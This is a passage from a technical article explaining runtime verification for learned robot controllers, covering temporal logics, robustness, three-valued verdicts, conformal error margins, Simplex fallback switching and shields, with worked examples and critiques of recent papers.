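# Runtime verification of learned robot behaviour when requirements refer to perceived objects

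## What a runtime monitor checks and how

Runtime verification checks a computer system while it runs. A separate program, the runtime monitor, follows the system step by step and reports when its behaviour violates a requirement that an engineer has written in a formal language. The name dates from a 2001 workshop, and some of the early work came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu had spacecraft and rovers in mind. The method suits robots well when the requirement concerns something a sensor measures, such as speed or the angle of a joint, but much less well when it concerns something the robot only sees, such as a cup, a flame or a person.

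Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup from a table to a tray. Its controller is a neural network that turns camera images into motor commands. Engineers trained it on recorded demonstrations instead of writing its rules by hand, so it is called a *learned policy*. The requirement is that the arm must not drop the cup before the cup reaches the tray.

A program can check this requirement only after someone has broken it into parts. The *trace* is the sequence of states or images that the robot records during a run, perhaps ten per second. The *predicates* "the gripper holds the cup" and "the cup is on the tray" are each true or false at every moment of the trace. The *specification* is a formula that joins the predicates with operators about time. The monitor reads the trace as it grows, evaluates the formula on the trace so far, and reports a *verdict*. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based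 Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same requirement as its opening example, with a deposit box in place of the tray.

A monitor's verdict depends heavily on its predicates. A force sensor in the fingers can largely settle whether the gripper holds something, but whether the cup is on the tray has to be judged from an image. The standard logic of monitoring assumes that the predicates' truth values are correct, and it is easiest to learn on that assumption.

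### One run or every run

A monitor checks only the run in progress. Model checking, an older technique, takes a model of the system and checks whether a formula holds on every infinite execution the model allows. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, points out that a monitor does not need a model, so it also works on a black box. When a model leaves possibilities open because nobody knows how the environment behaves, model checking can mislead, since some of the executions it covers may be impossible in reality.

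A proof obtained in advance is still better than an alarm, but it is rarely possible for neural policies that act on images. The proof has to cover every image the camera might produce in every state, so it needs a model of the camera and the scene as well as of the robot. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, describe the image-based case as largely open, and their own results, which improve on earlier work, give an idea of how difficult the problem is.

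The team's test problem is a car that must stop short of a stationary obstacle. The car's state consists of its distance and speed. The team replaced the camera, whose frames measure 32 by 32 pixels, with a generative network that renders an image for each state. They then divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each cell safe or find a crash in it. In greyscale, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in the other 3,464, using 1,043 hours of GPU time. The best earlier method had left 38% of the cells unresolved. In colour, 1,825 cells remained unresolved after 550 GPU-hours, nearly all of them not yet analysed. The team estimates that the full colour analysis would take about 3,600 hours.

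Scaling up looks harder than these totals suggest, because verification also depends on the network that estimates distance from the image. Many current vision networks rely on attention, an operation that verifiers cannot approximate efficiently. Within a budget of about 10 GPU-hours, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size, and 10 with a much larger attention network, as large as the one in the published benchmark. The largest network was the hardest to verify, but its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate as those of the other two. The proofs apply only to the substitute camera. No formal guarantee connects the rendered frames to a real camera, and the training frames came from a simulator.

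*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) mentions a different obstacle, which is that safety properties are hard to define in terms of images. Faster computers will not remove this obstacle. The braking benchmark avoids it because its property concerns distance, which is a number in the state, but a requirement such as "the cup is on the tray" has no such number readily available.

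Monitoring avoids the work of proving that a robot will meet its requirements, but the result is weaker. It covers only one execution, and for some requirements the alarm comes only after the harm has happened, as when a monitor reports that a cup has left the gripper. The alarm's usefulness depends on what it triggers, such as a stop or a call to a human operator.

### Always, eventually, until

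The usual language for such specifications is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977. It adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Each of them looks along the trace from some position $i$ onwards:

- $G\varphi$, "always": $\varphi$ holds at position $i$ and at every later one.
- $F\varphi$, "eventually": $\varphi$ holds at position $i$ or at some later one.
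- $\varphi\,U\,\psi$, "until": $\psi$ holds at some position $j$, now or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every position from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

Until is the only one that the logic needs as a primitive. "Eventually $\varphi$" is the same as "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" is the same as "not eventually not $\varphi$". In symbols, with $\sigma$ for the trace, Kapoor and colleagues give until its standard meaning:

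$$\sigma,i \models \varphi\,U\,\psi \iff \exists j \ge i \text{ such that } \sigma,j \models \psi \text{ and } \forall k \in [i,j),\ \sigma,k \models \varphi$$

From the moment of the grasp, the cup requirement is *holding* $U$ *onTray*. Because *holding* is required only until just before position $j$, the gripper may open at the same step the cup arrives. The formula is stricter than the English sentence. An arm that grips the cup and never moves again has not dropped it, but it violates the formula because *until* requires the cup to reach the tray eventually. The weak until, $\varphi\,W\,\psi$, also accepts a run where $\varphi$ holds forever. Small gaps between a sentence and its formula are common, which is a good reason to test a specification on a few imagined runs before trusting a monitor that checks it.

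### Robustness

A yes-or-no answer discards information that a robot usually has. An arm that passes a person at 51 centimetres and one that passes at two metres both satisfy a half-metre rule. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a temporal logic for real-valued signals. Its predicates are inequalities that can be written as $h(x_t) \ge 0$, where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $h$ computes a margin from it. For the half-metre rule, $h$ is the distance in metres minus 0.5.

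The *robustness* of a formula carries that margin up through the operators. A positive number means that the trace satisfies the formula with that much to spare, a negative number that it violates the formula by that much. The rules replace logic by minimum and maximum:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| predicate | $h(x_t)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | minus the robustness of $\varphi$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two |
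| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two |
| always $\varphi$ | the minimum of $\varphi$'s robustness over the steps in question |
| eventually $\varphi$ | the maximum over those steps |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | for each candidate step $j$, the minimum of $\psi$ at $j$ and of $\varphi$ at all steps before $j$; then the maximum over $j$ |

Suppose the specification is "always more than 0.5 m from the person", and four successive measurements give distances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 m. Subtracting 0.5 m leaves margins of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 m. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin, −0.1 m, which means the arm broke the rule by 10 cm at its worst. If the specification were "eventually more than 0.5 m from the person", the robustness would be the largest margin, 0.4 m.

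A monitor can do this while the robot moves, and for "always" it has to store only one number, the smallest margin so far. After each of the four measurements, that number is 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The decline is visible before the violation, so a controller can react to it, which it could not do if the monitor reported only "no violation yet". At exactly half a metre the margin is zero. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) counts zero as satisfaction by convention, although "more than half a metre" strictly excludes it.

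Minimum and maximum also do not amplify measurement error. If every margin is wrong by at most 5 centimetres, the robustness of any formula built from these rules is wrong by at most 5 centimetres, however deeply the operators are nested. In the example, the true value would lie between −0.15 and −0.05, so the verdict would not change. However, the arithmetic ignores units. When one predicate is measured in metres and another in newtons, the minimum is the smaller number, regardless of which breach is worse. The engineer has to put the margins on a common scale first for the size of the robustness to be meaningful, though its sign is correct either way.

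### Verdicts on an unfinished run

G, F and U are defined over a whole trace, which is infinite in LTL. A monitor has only a finite prefix of that trace, which can refute "always" but never confirm it. After the measurements 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the robustness so far is +0.1, but the next measurement may be 0.4, so we cannot conclude that the arm *always* keeps its distance. Once a measurement of 0.4 arrives, the requirement is violated regardless of what the arm does later.

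The reverse holds for "eventually the cup is on the tray", which a finite prefix can confirm but never refute. Once the cup is on the tray, the requirement is permanently satisfied. Until then, the cup could still arrive later, no matter how much time has passed.

For this reason monitors commonly use three verdicts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, state the rule that Andreas Bauer and colleagues introduced for this three-valued version of LTL. For a finite prefix $t$ and a formula $\varphi$, the verdict is

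- *satisfied*, if every infinite continuation of $t$ satisfies $\varphi$;
- *violated*, if no infinite continuation of $t$ satisfies $\varphi$;
- *undecided*, if some do and some do not.

In a three-valued monitor, a definite verdict is permanent, as Bollig proves, and only "undecided" can change. A monitor that reports the sign of the robustness over the prefix has only two outputs, and a negative one can later change. For "eventually the cup is on the tray", the output is negative at every step before the cup arrives, which means "not yet" rather than "violated".

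The three-valued monitor for the cup requirement is tiny. It uses the identity that $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ holds now exactly if $\psi$ holds now, or if $\varphi$ holds now and $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ holds at the next step. If the cup is on the tray, the verdict is "satisfied". If it is not on the tray but the gripper holds it, the verdict stays "undecided" and the monitor checks the same formula at the next step. If neither holds, the arm has dropped the cup and the verdict is "violated". This step-by-step rewriting is called formula progression. Amjad and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that it reaches a definite verdict on exactly those prefixes that settle the question, provided that the program detects every rewritten formula that has become trivially true or trivially false. Implementations often use a simplifier that takes less computation, and may then report a verdict later than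 necessary.

The same machine can monitor the weak until. The two formulas differ in truth value only on a run where the arm holds the cup forever, and on that run the machine outputs "undecided" at every step.

The verdict of a formula, unlike its robustness, cannot in general be computed from the verdicts of its parts. "Eventually the gripper is open, or eventually it is not open" is true before the robot has done anything, although both halves are still undecided. If the second half is replaced by "eventually the light is off", both halves are again undecided, but now so is the whole formula. A common solution is to translate the complete formula beforehand into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a verdict attached to each. The automaton can be very large for a long formula (the construction is doubly exponential in the worst case), but following it during the run takes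 little computation.

How useful the three verdicts are depends on the form of the formula. A formula is a *safety* property if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps, and a *co-safety* property if every satisfaction can. Bollig classifies the basic patterns, and the table adds two more that follow from the definitions.

| Formula | Example | Every violation shows in finite time | Every satisfaction shows in finite time |
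|---|---|---|---|
| $G\,p$ | the arm always keeps its distance | yes | no |
| $F\,p$ | the cup eventually reaches the tray | no | yes |
| $p\,U\,q$ | the gripper holds the cup until the tray, and the tray comes | no | yes |
| $p\,W\,q$ | the gripper holds the cup until the tray, if the tray comes | yes | no |
| $G\,F\,p$ | the arm returns to its rest position again and again | no | no |
| $G(r \Rightarrow F\,a)$ | whenever someone asks for the cup, the arm eventually hands it over | no | no |

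A monitor is useless for the last two rows because no prefix can settle whether the formula holds. Amjad and colleagues show this with the request pattern, where any prefix can be continued with unanswered requests, which violates the formula, or with answers only, which satisfies it. Such formulas are not rare. Mascle, Neider and colleagues, in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, repeated an experiment by Bauer and colleagues and found that 44% of the experiment's formulas were not monitorable in the three-valued sense.

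Their remedy is a logic with graded truth values, which distinguishes whether a property holds always, from some point on, infinitely often, at least once, or never. If a drone wobbles at take-off and then flies steadily, an ordinary monitor for "always stable" reports only a violation. The graded monitor reports the violation at take-off, and later also reports that the drone has been stable at some time. Every formula in the experiment became monitorable under this logic. This is a real but partial gain, because "monitorable" here means that some part of the graded verdict gets settled, and the part an operator cares about may stay open.

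A simpler solution in robotics is to add a deadline, which most manipulation tasks have anyway. The monitor then gives a definite verdict on "the cup reaches the tray within ten seconds" after ten seconds at the latest. For "the arm hands over the cup within five seconds of the request", it gives a definite verdict on each request within five seconds.

### Formulas about the past

Unfinished runs are a problem only for operators that look forward. Past-time logic uses operators that look back, such as "once", meaning at this step or some earlier one, and "historically", meaning at this step and every earlier one. These formulas refer only to the current and earlier steps, so the monitor can always give a definite yes or no, or a definite robustness value, at each step.

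Hoxha and colleagues restrict their monitors to past-time STL for this reason. Each operator has a time window: $\boxdot_{[a,b]}\varphi$ takes the minimum of $\varphi$'s robustness over the steps from $t-b$ to $t-a$, and a "once" operator takes the maximum over the same window. The value at time $t$ therefore depends on a fixed stretch of recent history and requires no prediction. Suppose the arm from the earlier example backs away from the person, and the next three distances are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 m. A monitor for "more than 0.5 m throughout the last three steps" gives the following results:

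| Step | Distance (m) | Margin | Minimum over last three steps | Minimum since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The windowed value recovers three steps after the breach, so an operator needs it to decide whether the arm may resume work. The value since the start never recovers, and is the one that someone investigating the run afterwards needs.

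Many safety requirements about the future can be rewritten as equivalent requirements about the past. In the cup example, at every step after the grasp, either the gripper is holding the cup or the cup has been on the tray at that step or an earlier one. This condition is equivalent to the weak until. The monitor checks it at each step and raises the alarm the first time it fails. Past-time formulas cannot require the cup to reach the tray eventually, so an engineer who wants that needs to set a deadline and check, once it has passed, whether the cup arrived in time.

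### Images as numbers, and how far to trust them

All of this requires predicates that a program can evaluate. When the robot's evidence is an image, an *encoder* usually turns the pixels into suitable numbers first. An encoder is a neural network that takes an observation and returns a vector, called the observation's *embedding*. It is trained so that similar observations tend to have embeddings that are close together, as measured by an ordinary distance such as the straight-line distance between the vectors. Two widely used encoders are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with their captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone. Some encoders take a short series of frames, so that the embedding can reflect motion. The individual numbers in an embedding generally have no meaning that a person could name, and what counts as similar depends on how the developers trained the network.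 An image of a held cup and an image of a cup just released may have embeddings that are close together, even if a predicate must distinguish them. One can still train another network to estimate a physical quantity from the embedding, or define predicates directly by the distance to a reference image's embedding, as Embedding Temporal Logic does.

Either way the monitor now relies on a learned component that makes mistakes, and it needs a figure for how large they are. *Split conformal prediction* supplies one from data, without assumptions about the shape of the errors. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a person from camera images. The procedure has four steps:

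1. Set aside $n$ examples that played no part in training and for which the true distance is on record.
2. Compute a score for each, here the absolute difference between the estimated and the true distance.
3. Sort the scores, choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, and compute $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest score as the margin.

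A new example's score will then be no larger than the margin with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With nine scores and $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = 0.8 \times 10 = 8$. If the scores are errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.20 m, the margin is the eighth smallest, 0.12 m.

To see why, suppose the new score is ranked with the nine old ones from lowest to highest. If nothing distinguishes the new example from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It is therefore among the lowest eight with probability 8/10, and in that case it does not exceed the eighth-lowest old score. Ties can only raise the probability of not exceeding that score. The formula uses $n+1$ because the new score is counted along with the $n$ old ones. This also limits which guarantees are possible with few scores. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and nine scores, $k$ is 10, but there is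 no tenth old score. A 95% guarantee needs at least nineteen old scores.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes the new example from the others is called *exchangeability*. It means that shuffling the old and new examples together would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy it. Consecutive video frames do not, because each is nearly a copy of the one before, and thirty frames from one second of film provide much less information than thirty frames from thirty runs. Hoxha and colleagues therefore assume exchangeability between whole episodes, not between frames. A new camera or a different kitchen breaks the assumption. Retraining the policy can also break it by leading the robot into situations absent from the held-out runs. Even when the assumption holds, the 80% is an average over both possible calibration sets and new cases,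 so the rate for a particular kind of case, such as people in dark clothing or cups made of glass, may be lower.

The guarantee makes the monitor conservative, so it can raise false alarms. With a margin of 0.12 m, the monitor treats an estimate of 0.65 m as a true distance of at least 0.53 m, which satisfies the half-metre rule. It treats an estimate of 0.60 m as a true distance of at least 0.48 m, so it raises the alarm, although the person may well be 0.60 m away.

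## Monitoring learned robots through their state variables

Engineers use a monitor's verdicts to audit recorded runs, alert an operator, hand control to a trusted fallback controller, block a single unsafe action, or choose what to retrain. The use determines how accurate and how early a verdict must be. A false alarm matters little if it only adds a line to a log, but much more if it stops a robot in the middle of a task. Monitors for these uses are usually *state-based*, meaning that their predicates are conditions on physical variables such as position, speed or distance.

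### Audits and alarms

An audit is useful when a robot can fail without anyone noticing. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues studied this problem in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, using drones that follow a computed plan rather than a learned policy. The planner guarantees success if certain assumptions about the drone and its surroundings hold. If an assumption fails in flight, the drone may still complete its plan, and the operator wrongly believes that the mission succeeded. The team calls this a silent mission failure.

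In one mission the drone searches for a target by photographing the ground zone by zone, and the plan assumes that each photograph covers its whole zone. While the camera is capturing, the monitor checks that the drone is close to its intended position and tilted by less than about three degrees. It does not use the photographs themselves. If the check fails, a logger stores the values so that someone can later see which zones the drone may not have searched properly.

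The same team also used a monitor during flight, on a simulated patrol of three locations. The monitor simulates the path ahead from the drone's position, its attitude and the wind. If the predicted path passes too far from the centre of a location, the drone tries the visit again. If the path misses the location entirely, the drone skips that location, and if the drone drifts too far off course, it aborts the mission. When the team raised the wind speed, the predicted error passed 100 metres and the drone computed new trajectories until one reached the location. Later the wind became too strong, and the drone returned to its launch point.

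Alerting a human only works if the human can respond. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Automatic voice warnings and three radio calls from the instructor had no effect. A collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

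### Switching to a fallback controller

The F-16 system is an example of run time assurance, in which a monitor can override an unverified controller, whether a person or a neural network. A common form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components as a high-performance controller without guarantees, a high-assurance controller that keeps the system safe, and a decision module that switches between them. In a learned robot, the policy is the high-performance controller. The high-assurance controller does not have to be able to do the robot's task. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference between the two controllers as fundamental to Simplex.

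The decision module has to switch to the fallback before a safety constraint is violated. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it satisfies the safety constraints now, and *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, an example from Hobbs and colleagues, is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because the car can no longer brake in time.

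Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the example of a rover whose fallback simply brakes as hard as it can. From speed $v$, with maximum deceleration $a$, the rover needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. A state is recoverable if this braking distance is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle. Suppose the maximum deceleration is 2 m/s² and the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds. One round of its work looks like this:

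1. It reads the rover's speed, 2 m/s, and the distance to the nearest obstacle, 1.1 m.
2. It receives the policy's proposed action, which is to carry on at the same speed.
3. It predicts the state at the next step: still 2 m/s, but now 0.9 m from the obstacle.
4. It computes the braking distance at that speed, which is 1 m. The predicted state is therefore not recoverable.
5. It rejects the proposed action and lets the fallback brake immediately, while there is still 1.1 m left.

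To act in time, the module needs the current state, a prediction of how that state can change before the next check, and the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback works. If the prediction is uncertain, the module can compute all the states the robot might reach within one step and switch to the fallback if any of them is outside the recoverable set. A method that takes less computation is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one step and switch as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

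All of this depends on an accurate measurement of the state. Suppose the sensor reports 1.3 m when the true distance is 1.1 m. The module predicts 1.1 m for the next step, which is more than the braking distance, so it allows the action. One step later the rover is actually 0.9 m away, and even if it brakes at once it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers have access to the full state. They note that reconstructing a missing part of the state from past states and actions is often possible but error-prone.

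*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks at runtime, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands.

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over, so the rover would stop and never finish its task. Phan and colleagues return control to the policy when a simulation of the next several steps triggers no new switch, or when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. Both conditions are stricter than only checking that no switch is needed now, which keeps control from passing back and forth at every step.

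A safe fallback is less obvious for a robot arm, since stopping does not help when a cup is slipping. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for vision-language-action models (VLAs), learned policies that take images and a language instruction and output robot actions. A network is trained to predict, from camera images and the robot's joint readings, how likely a collision or an object failure is and how soon it will happen. Depending on the prediction, a small controller lets the policy continue, saves the current pose as a safe waypoint, or moves the arm back to a recent waypoint so that the policy can try again. In tests on a real robot and on 24 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, this reduced hazard cases by roughly 70% without lowering task success. The method does not guarantee safety, because a learned network decides when to retreat. The network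 also has to predict a drop before it happens, since moving the arm back does not pick the cup up again.

### Blocking a single action

A monitor can also leave the policy in control and replace only its unsafe actions. Such a monitor is often called a shield. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general form as a function that takes the state and the desired action and returns the actual action, which must keep the system safe and should otherwise be as close as possible to the desired one.

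Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, in *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a simple version called WiseML. Their agent learns by trial and error to cross a grid of cells, some of which contain water that kills it. At each step:

1. A perception component turns the agent's raw observations into conditions, such as "there is water ahead".
2. The agent proposes an action, such as moving forward.
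3. The monitors check the proposed action, together with the conditions, against requirements written as temporal formulas.
4. If the action would violate none of them, the agent carries it out. Otherwise the program executes a safe action that the designer has chosen, or asks the agent for another proposal.
5. After an attempted violation, the agent receives a small penalty, so that it learns to avoid such actions.

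Checking one step ahead is enough here because the agent has no momentum. A shield for the rover would have to account for braking distance, as the decision module does.

Mallozzi and colleagues trained agents in 150 random grids, ten times with the monitors and ten times without. The agents with monitors never stepped into the water. Among the runs in which learning converged, the agents without monitors died on average about 2,700 to 8,300 times per run, depending on grid size. Learning also converged more often with the monitors, in 96% of runs against 78% on the smallest grids and in 66% against 2% on the largest. But the monitors also did part of the agent's task by making it open doors and switch on lights, so the gain in learning cannot be credited to blocking alone.

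The result of zero deaths holds, in the team's words, "assuming that the perception layer is perfect". This assumption matters because the monitors use the same observations as the agent. For example, neither can detect water in a dark room, so one formula requires the light to be on before the agent enters.

*PIER* (2026) describes a robotic manipulation system that allows an action only if certain perceptual checks succeed. The paper cautions that these checks alone do not provide runtime assurance, because the system has no verified backup controller and no proof about the robot's dynamics.

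### Choosing what to retrain

The learner can also train on blocked actions, but the training method matters. Phan and colleagues compared two methods on a simulated inverted pendulum. In one, the learner trained on the fallback action that replaced its unsafe proposal. In the other, it trained on its own proposal with a large penalty attached. After a million training steps, the team tested the policies from 1,000 random starting states. The policies trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. This is probably because a learner that trains only on corrected actions gets no signal that its own were bad. The team's architecture uses the penalty method while the fallback is in control. The policy keeps proposing actions, a simulator computes what they would have led to, and the policy trains on the results before it takes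 over again.

Retraining can also take place between sets of recorded runs. In *ROVER*, first circulated under the name SAFE-SMART, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) imagine a regulator who can observe a robot but cannot look inside its policy. The regulator writes requirements in signal temporal logic, records a hundred or so runs, and computes the robustness of each run for each requirement. Three numbers then summarise the runs for one requirement:

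- The *total robustness value* (TRV) is the sum of the robustness over all runs.
- The *largest robustness value* (LRV) is, despite its name, the minimum, so it describes the worst run.
- The *average violation robustness value* (AVRV) is the mean over only those runs that violate the requirement.

Suppose four runs have robustness 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.5 m for the half-metre rule. Then the TRV is −0.1, the LRV is −0.5 and the AVRV is −0.3. If all three are strongly negative, the regulator recommends improving the policy. An LRV far below the AVRV suggests rare but severe failures, so the regulator asks for an analysis of edge cases instead. The designer then changes the reward and retrains.

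Sakano and colleagues tried this on a driver in the video game Mario Kart and on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in simulation. For the game they increased the penalties for speeding and for leaving the track. For the robot they increased the penalty for being close to obstacles and added one for jerky turning. The share of runs that satisfied each requirement changed as follows:

| Requirement | Before | After | Rise in points |
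|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Kart: if off the track, return within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | 91 |
| Kart: after a sharp turn begins, do not accelerate until it levels out | 87% | 95% | 8 |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% | 27 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | 36 |
| Robot: if within 0.5 m of an obstacle, move away within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | 22 |

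The paper reports an average rise of 43.8%, but the rises in its table average 39.5 percentage points. The discrepancy comes from the rule on sharp turns, for which a caption gives a rise of 53 points instead of 27. More importantly, the team did not compare the retrained policy with one that trained for longer on the old reward. They describe the original TurtleBot policy as under-trained and gave it a few hundred more episodes, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra training. The team also ran both policies on a real TurtleBot, where the retrained one drove more smoothly, but they do not report how many of those runs satisfied the rules.

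The violation measures can also mislead. For the rule about accelerating after turns, the number of violating runs fell from 13 to 5 in a hundred after retraining, but the AVRV worsened from −1.56 to −2.13 and the worst run stayed the same. Retraining probably removed the mild violations and left the severe ones. For the rule about staying on the track, every violating run has a robustness of exactly −19, both before and after retraining. Robustness measures severity only if the underlying variable does, and here the predicate is a category, "the surface is track", so the −19 probably reflects how the game encodes surfaces and not how far the kart strayed.

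### Keeping a specification active during a task

In ROVER, people wrote the formulas and used them after the runs. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, generate a formula from a spoken-style instruction and use it while the robot works. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, translates the instruction into signal temporal logic. It has to build the formula from a fixed library of predicates, such as "grasped" or "placed". The result has two parts:

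$$\varphi = (G\chi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G\chi_p) \wedge (\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_n)$$

Each $\chi_i$ is a constraint that must hold throughout, and each $\varphi_j$ is a goal with a time window. The system splits the task into one subtask per goal and attaches all the constraints to every subtask. For example, if the instruction is to put a bowl in a drawer without coming near a glass, the subtasks are opening the drawer, picking up the bowl and placing it, and the arm must keep its distance from the glass during all three.

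The formula directly affects the arm's movements. Ten times per second, a controller looks 1.6 seconds ahead and chooses movements that follow a planned path while keeping robustness high. The controller is conventional and based on a model of the arm, although in simulation a learned network proposes the grasps. STeP therefore provides more evidence about using specifications than about monitoring a learned policy.

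A monitor runs alongside the controller and calls the VLM back to revise the plan when the robustness of a safety constraint falls too low or when a goal's time window ends before the arm has reached the goal. For ordinary goals, it ignores negative robustness, which means only that the arm has not reached the goal yet. In one experiment, a ketchup bottle prevented a drawer from closing. The VLM received a record of the attempt, including robustness values that showed the drawer had stopped partway. With up to three revisions, the arm succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 4 of 20 without the record.

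For the main test, the team added requirements to LIBERO tasks, such as areas to avoid, an order of actions or a waiting time. The resulting benchmark, LIBERO-Constrained, has 49 combinations of task and requirement. *Safe success* means that the robot completed the task without violating any requirement.

| System | Task success | Runs with a violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STeP | 88% | 20% | 80% |
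| SmolVLA | 35% | 53% | 14% |
| VLM-MPC-Cost | 27% | 55% | 20% |

SmolVLA is a VLA. VLM-MPC-Cost is a version of STeP without temporal logic, in which the VLM uses the same predicates to write a cost function for the controller. On requirements about time, STeP reached 73% safe success, while SmolVLA and VLM-MPC-Cost reached 0%. Violation rates can mislead on their own. On tasks that combined several kinds of requirement, SmolVLA and STeP both violated something in 14% of runs, but SmolVLA completed none of these tasks.

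In these simulations, STeP read the objects' identities and positions from the simulator's internal state, whereas SmolVLA had to work from images. The gap between 80% and 14% therefore reflects STeP's better information as well as its specification. STeP and VLM-MPC-Cost share most of their design, so comparing them is fairer, and the gap is still 60 points.

On a real UR3e arm there is no internal state to read, so the team segmented the camera image, had a model label each object, and used a depth camera to compute the position of its centre. STeP again achieved more safe successes than VLM-MPC-Cost in all four kinds of task, by up to 45 points. But a wrong label or a poor depth reading now directly affects the computed robustness, and the monitor has no independent way to detect the error.

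### Monitoring beside training and proof

Monitoring is one of several ways to use a formal specification with a learned robot. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and compares what each approach offers.

| Approach | When | What it provides | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification-guided training | before use | a policy more likely to satisfy the formula | the formula as a reward, a loss or an input, and training data |
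| Offline verification | before use | a proof for all starting states in a given set | usually a model of the robot and its surroundings |
| Runtime monitoring | during use | a verdict on the current run | predicates that a program can evaluate at each step |

In offline verification, the methods that handle the richest formulas scale worst. Methods that divide the world into discrete states support almost any temporal formula, but they need known dynamics, and the number of states grows very quickly as the system gets larger. Reachability methods, which compute where the robot can go, mostly handle requirements of the form "reach this region and avoid that one". Certificate functions scale best, but they prove only that a system stays within a region or settles into a stable state. When a neural network represents the certificate, the certificate may not hold in states that the training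 did not cover.

Specification-guided training has no such limit on policy size, but it only encourages the required behaviour. A monitor is therefore still useful after training, and it can check the same formula.

The survey also distinguishes monitors that check a written specification from monitors that look for known failures or unusual states, or ask a VLM whether something is wrong. It reports that the second group has worked on real manipulation tasks with one and two arms, and describes precise specifications for such complex robots as a goal for future research.

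The main limit on written specifications is the input to the formula. The standard theory assumes a *labelling function*, which maps each state to the predicates that are true in it, and in the successful examples someone had supplied most of what that function needs. The game provided the kart's speed and the surface under it. The drone had position readings and a list of no-fly zones, and its designers replaced "the photograph covers the zone" with limits on tilt and position. The simulator gave STeP the location of every object. A robot with only a camera has no such function for "the cup is on the tray", and even defining when that predicate is true is hard.

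## Why requirements about recognised objects do not reduce to sensor values

Consider a slightly different cup requirement: the gripper must not release the cup until it is over the tray. Suppose the monitor has no camera and receives only what many robot arms measure, namely the joint angles $q$, the width $w$ between the fingers, and the force $f$ with which they press on whatever is between them. The arm's geometry converts the joint angles into the gripper's position $p(q)$. If the cup is 8 cm wide and the tray has a fixed place on the table, an engineer could write

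$$(7 < w < 9 \,\wedge\, f > 2)\ \,W\,\ (p(q) \in R)$$

with the width in centimetres, the force in newtons, and $R$ as the region above the tray. The monitor can evaluate every part of this formula at every step.

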